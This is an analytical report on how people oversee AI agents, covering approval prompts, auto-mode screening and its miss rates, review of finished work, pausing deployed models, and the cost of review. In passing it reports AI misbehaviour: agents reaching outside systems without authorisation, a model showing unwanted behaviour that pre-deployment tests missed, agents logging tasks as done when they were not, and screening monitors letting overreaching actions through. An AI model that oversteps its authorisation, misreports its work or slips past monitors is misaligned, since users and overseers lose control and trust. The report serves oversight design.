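In many settings, this design would require few approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible. Asking a person to approve only those would mean about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. The seminar agent would need many more, since most of its important actions are emails. A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it, for example if the agent enters the wrong date in the shared calendar and a speaker books a train for that day.

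Permissions become less useful as users widen them to avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether, according to Anthropic. A deployer should check which permissions its staff have granted, because the default settings may no longer apply.

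### Watching and interrupting

Under this design, the person is on the loop. Anthropic found that Claude Code users move towards this arrangement with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

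Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. But interruptions could rise even if users were paying less attention, because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. The Decoder reads the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit both Anthropic's reading and The Decoder's, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

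In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate therefore partly measures impatience and convenience, and it doesn't show how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help a user who isn't watching, provided the agent recognises its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

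The data have several other limits. They come from one company between late 2025 and early 2026, and the figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. They may also have been doing harder tasks. Software is easier to supervise than many other kinds of work because people can test it before release.

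The figures for agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models are less certain, because Claude classified the actions. It labeled 73% of them as having some human involvement, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these shares as upper limits. But a company may also review the work later in ways Anthropic cannot see.

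A person watching an agent may also need to react quickly or stay attentive for a long time. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice and stop a mistake. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns had grown to more than 45 minutes. Bainbridge thought people could watch an uneventful process effectively for no more than half an hour.

### Automated screening

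Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with "auto mode", which it made the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. A second AI model checks risky types of action before they take effect. If it blocks one, the agent normally looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

The screening starts with a quick check that deliberately blocks too much, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

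| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. With only 52 dangerous actions in the sample, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. If one in 1,000 screened actions were dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the two stages would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones. They would also block about 40 harmless ones, so most blocks would be mistakes even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%.

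In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. With the seminar, if the student writes "sort out the November clash", the agent might cancel a confirmed speaker, and the screening model might treat the instruction as permission. An approver who knows what she meant is better placed to catch the mistake, if she reads the approval prompt.

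In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the other 11% would still have gone through. Adding a tired approver would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

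Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and another AI model graded the harm. The safety system may also have flagged sessions for different reasons in the two modes.

The results support using screening to replace approving actions out of habit, but they don't show that screening is better than careful review. Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A deployer can follow this advice by sending such changes to a person even when the screening model does not flag them. It should also have someone check a random sample of the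 allowed actions, for the same reason it audits unflagged cases elsewhere.

### Reviewing the finished work

Many users would rather leave an agent alone and check the result afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is the best study of how well this works. It reports three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that uses a web browser and shows a log of its steps with screenshots.

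In the first experiment, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two. A reviewer therefore has to check the results of the agent's actions directly, such as the contents of the basket or the emails it has sent.

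The second experiment tested three types of summary of completed tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text with citations linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised that an answer was wrong, or that the evidence was insufficient, in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citations and 15 of 23 with the specification. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have done better because its tasks were easier.

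For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full log and compared this new display with the standard one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. The published averages make it possible to work out the counts:

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
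| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but they did not find any more of them. It also made them more confident when they were wrong. With the standard display, participants were noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted, so a deployer could have asked for a second opinion whenever confidence was low. With the new display, low confidence no longer signaled a wrong answer. This may be because a green tick appeared beside a requirement whenever the agent logged it as completed, even if it was not.

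The samples are small, and the confidence interval for the increase in participants' confidence about wrong answers barely excludes zero. Participants could also redo the task themselves on the web, which some said they would not bother to do in everyday life. The result is still a good reason to test a review screen by counting the errors people find with it, since users may like a screen that does not help them find more.

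Review at the end is easier to test than the other designs, because a deployer can save a set of completed tasks and calculate what would have happened if a person had reviewed different shares of them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 agent systems that answered questions about patients' records, sending some answers to a clinician. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. One likely reason is that the second system's confidence was better at identifying its errors. The 76% target is low, since almost a quarter of the final answers could still be wrong.

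Saved runs cannot test oversight that changes what the agent does next. Chatrath and colleagues note that testing such designs requires new runs or a simulation, much as shadowing an agent requires a copy of its environment.

Another limit of reviewing finished work is that people may not do it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes that were written by coding agents and accepted by projects on GitHub in May and early June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The developer who ran the agent may have read the code first, so the share that nobody checked is probably lower. Where reviewers are scarce, requiring them to read every change can create a bottleneck.

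### Pausing an agent that is already in use

Sometimes the right intervention is to withdraw the whole system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work independently for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed.

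Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would never approve. If the monitor finds a problem, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the work and decide whether to continue. In the seminar example, such a monitor could detect that the agent had offered the same date to two speakers, which checking each email separately would miss.

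OpenAI then reran some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. Staff regained limited access, and OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before publication.

This is a good model of how to pause a system, because OpenAI limited access from the start and changed both the model and its supervision before restoring access. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no counts, judged the severity itself and tested the safeguards on situations like those that had inspired them. A few quiet weeks with limited access provide little evidence about rare failures. The monitor also relies on the user's judgement after an alert, so too many false alarms could bring back approval fatigue. OpenAI says it made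 the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

Agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026. In one such incident at OpenAI in September, an alert came after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening.

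A deployer can find such delays in advance by running drills that time how long the agent takes to stop after an alert. The person who receives the alert should have permission to stop the agent without waiting for a manager. She also needs a list of what the agent has already done. If the seminar agent stops after inviting two of the four speakers, the student has to know which two, or she may invite them again and miss the others.

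## Weighing review against the gains from automation

Companies mostly deploy agents to save labour. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of respondents with a deployed agent named higher productivity as a reason for building it, and 72% named fewer hours of human work. Checking the agent's output uses up some of the hours saved, so a deployer needs to know how much time review takes and what it prevents.

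### The cost account

Suppose a company processes 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An invoice takes a clerk 10 minutes by hand. With a model, the clerk needs 3 minutes to check the result and 10 minutes to repair a wrong one. The model is wrong on 5% of invoices, and clerks catch 80% of its errors. If they check everything, the average time per invoice is

3 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 10 = 3.4 minutes

That comes to 567 hours a month, compared with 1,667 by hand. The clerks correct 400 of the model's 500 errors and miss 100.

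Now suppose the company can identify the 20% of invoices that contain 70% of the errors. Checking these 2,000 invoices and repairing 280 errors takes 147 hours, or 0.88 minutes per invoice averaged over all 10,000, and leaves 220 errors. This is about half an hour per error repaired. Reviewing every invoice would take 420 more hours and repair 120 more errors, or 3.5 hours for each additional error.

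The table adds two assumptions, that an hour of a clerk's time costs $40 and that clerks working by hand get 2% of invoices wrong.

| Arrangement | Staff hours | Errors left | Monthly cost if an error costs $50 | Monthly cost if an error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks do everything by hand | 1,667 | 200 | $77,000 | $167,000 |
| Model without review | 0 | 500 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Review of the riskiest 20% | 147 | 220 | $17,000 | $116,000 |
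| Review of everything | 567 | 100 | $28,000 | $73,000 |

Among the three arrangements that use the model, reviewing nothing is cheapest if an error costs less than about $21, reviewing everything is cheapest above $140, and reviewing only the riskiest fifth of cases is cheapest in between. These thresholds come from applying the rule for single cases to a month's work.

The estimate of 3.5 hours per error averted is probably too low. Only 150 of the other 8,000 invoices contain an error, so clerks will probably catch a smaller share of those errors. If they caught 50% instead of 80%, full review would avert 75 additional errors at 5.5 hours each. If they caught 80% but also changed 1% of the correct answers to wrong ones, the net gain would be about 42 errors at more than ten hours each.

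The comparison should also include the shadow run. During the run, clerks still process every invoice by hand, and somebody has to judge the disagreements, which takes 167 hours if experts spend 10 minutes on each of 1,000 invoices. A two-month run also delays a saving of 1,100 hours a month, though those hours are lost only if the model turns out to be good enough to use. The company would recover both the experts' time and the delayed savings within about ten weeks of going live with full review.

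The model's running costs are easy to forget, but they are not always small. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 called them negligible compared with the pay of the experts who would otherwise do the work. At OpenAI, however, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at public prices by mid-August 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

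### When checking costs as much as doing

In the invoice example, full review would stop saving time if each check took 9.6 minutes. The limit is lower for a worse model. If half the answers were wrong, repairs would add an average of 4 minutes per invoice, and a 6-minute check would eliminate the time saved.

Some work is much quicker to check than to do. Finding an hour that suits five busy people can take all morning, but checking a proposed hour only requires looking at five calendars. To check whether a summary of a contract omits an important clause, however, the reviewer has to read the contract, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

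A manager can shorten any check by telling people to read less, but they will then catch fewer errors. Suppose the clerks glance at every invoice for one minute and catch 30% of the errors. This takes 192 hours and leaves 350 errors. Checking only the riskiest fifth properly takes less time and leaves fewer errors, at 147 hours and 220 errors.

### The estimate in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar calculation to longer tasks. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks used in the calculation, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review the model's attempt.

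The estimate assumes that the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself if she isn't satisfied. If *w* is the model's win rate, the share of tasks on which graders preferred its work to the human's, then

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time to do the task

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, and the expert works 1.12 times as fast as she would alone.

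| Model | Win rate | Speed gain if nobody reviews | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A model saves time under this scheme only if its win rate is higher than the time for one attempt and its review, divided by the time the expert takes to do the task alone. Here that threshold is about 28%, and GPT-4o slowed the expert down because its win rate was lower. These models are old now, but even a newer model that won every time would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast if she still spent 109 minutes checking each result.

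The last column is based on the assumptions that the expert keeps asking until she is satisfied and that each attempt has the same chance of success. The second assumption is too optimistic, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Suppose GPT-5 won 68% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, which also averages 39%. Repeated tries would then take about 650 minutes per task, much longer than working by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the calculation also errs in the other direction, because the expert would improve her instructions and review faster after the first attempt.

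Other assumptions in the estimate make the model look worse than it is. The expert throws away any output that does not beat a human's, even a usable one. Other graders rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing outputs as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, she would redo at most 18% of the tasks and work about 2.2 times as fast. The estimate also omits the time a supervisor would often spend reviewing a human's work.

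The estimate understates the cost of mistakes. It assumes that the expert always recognises a bad result, although the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. It also omits the cost of catastrophic errors, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Graders judged about 3% of the losing outputs catastrophic, or up to 2% of all tasks. If reviewers caught 80% of these, roughly one task in 270 would still end in a catastrophe. One try with GPT-5 saves about $55 per task, so catastrophes that cost more than about $15,000 each would cancel the savings.

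### A company that doubled its output

The best field evidence on the burden of review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the project.

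The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with their coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain is a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects for adoption itself, one of which was not statistically significant.

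The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the work:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

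People did not review less in total. Twenty-one percent of the larger volume is about two-thirds more commented pull requests than 39% of the smaller one. But the number that no colleague reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. (Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading.)

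The study therefore measures a shortage of review directly, but it does not show that review held output down. Output doubled because the company let more changes through without a person reading them. It is uncertain whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, the problems a thoughtful reviewer would be most likely to prevent.

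Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though the cause is less certain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without an explicit review, but some of these may have been rejections, which would need no review.

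### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting three generations of tools raised the number of commits (small recorded changes to code) by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

The contrast is a little unfair, because the 180% includes commits by agents that work on their own, whose effect on releases the study doesn't estimate. Without those agents, the figures are 140% and 30%, still a large gap.

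Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, including review. Their own results show that formal review of pull requests can explain only part of it:

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Most of the loss occurs before anyone opens a pull request, and so before a colleague could review the code. For autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, almost nothing is lost afterwards. For the agents, the drop from 65% to 20% could be due to review, but also to testing, deciding what to ship or putting more changes into each release. If a release now contains three new features instead of two, users get more but the number of releases stays the same.

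The study fitted a model of production to the autocomplete results rather than measuring how long anyone spent reviewing. It found that human effort and the output of earlier stages are hard to substitute for each other. With the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59%. The model also assumes that AI output that needs human review is worthless until someone reviews it. This assumption is too strict to describe what firms do, since the company that He and colleagues studied merged many changes without human review.

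Faster review would not remove the last bottleneck, which is getting people to use the software. In the app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps generally rose but their total use did not. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software. This is reasonable advice for a firm with finished changes waiting for approval, but it would do little for a firm whose apps have few users.

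### People who steer the agent

Some of the human work happens before there is anything to review. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of its researchers' successful agent tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded.

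This figure shows that people often had to be available, but not how much time they spent. A researcher who writes one two-minute correction during a task that would have taken her six hours still saves nearly all of that time, but she saves much less if she first has to study the agent's work for two hours. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, on which people may have spent a lot of time.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Even if they had done nothing but supervise, they would have had about 19 minutes to review each hour of agent work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

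### Reviewers as a queue

Averages hide what happens when reviewers are nearly always busy. Suppose one engineer reviews code changes that take 30 minutes on average and arrive at random. By a standard formula from queueing theory, which also assumes that review times vary widely, the average wait before she starts on a change is

review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of her time that reviews take up. At 80% the wait is two hours, at 95% it is nine and a half hours, and at 99% it is almost 50 hours. A small increase in output can therefore cause a large delay.

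When work arrives faster than people can review it, the queue keeps growing. If a company produces 110 changes a day but can review only 100, the backlog will reach 200 after 20 working days, and a new change will wait two days for review. Unless the company hires more reviewers, reviews fewer changes or produces fewer, reviewers are likely to read less of each change.

Waiting times at the company with the doubled output show this. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge and at least 114 hours at the peak. That threshold was still about 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered more fully, mainly because more of them bypassed commented human review. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting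 for size, author and month.

Delay is harmless for some work. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in overnight batches. But a voice agent on a phone call cannot wait for an approver. In the invoice example, if each day of waiting lost $1 in discounts per invoice, a two-day queue would add $20,000 a month to the cost of full review, nearly as much as the clerks' time.

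Capacity plans also need slack. Five clerks who each have 120 hours a month for review can supply 600 hours, enough for the 567 that full review takes. If one is ill for a month, about 1,500 invoices will go unchecked. A simple safeguard is to stop the model from starting new cases once the queue reaches a set length, so that a shortage of reviewers slows the work instead of weakening the checks.

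### Bottleneck or safeguard

Removing review makes sense where errors are cheap and easy to reverse. Few companies would spend 3.5 hours to prevent a $50 mistake. The time may also be better spent elsewhere. If the invoice company used some of it to cut the model's error rate from 5% to 2.3%, reviewing only the riskiest fifth of invoices would leave the same 100 errors as full review does now. Less review also doesn't always lead to worse results, as the Swedish mammography trial showed.

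But calling review a bottleneck assumes that the company would use the model without it. In the invoice example, once an error costs more than about $222, an unreviewed model is more expensive than clerks working by hand. A sensible company would then keep the clerks and save no time. With full review, it can use the model, save 1,100 hours a month and make half as many errors as before. Pan and colleagues found this arrangement in practice, where even agents that served outside customers typically assisted experts, who made the final check.

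This defence of review depends on the catch rate. If the clerks caught only 60% of the model's errors, full review would leave 200 errors, the same number as working by hand. Below 60%, the company would work faster but with more errors than by hand, while believing it had a safeguard. A deployer that cites its reviewers to justify automation should therefore have measured how many errors they catch.

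The company could also check more than a fifth of the invoices without checking all of them. If errors are spread evenly over the 8,000 lower-risk invoices, checking another 1,333 of them would bring the total down to 200 errors for 217 hours of work. That would match the clerks' old accuracy in about an eighth of the time.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. The engineers in their study had a target for merged pull requests, which they could meet whether or not anyone had read the code.
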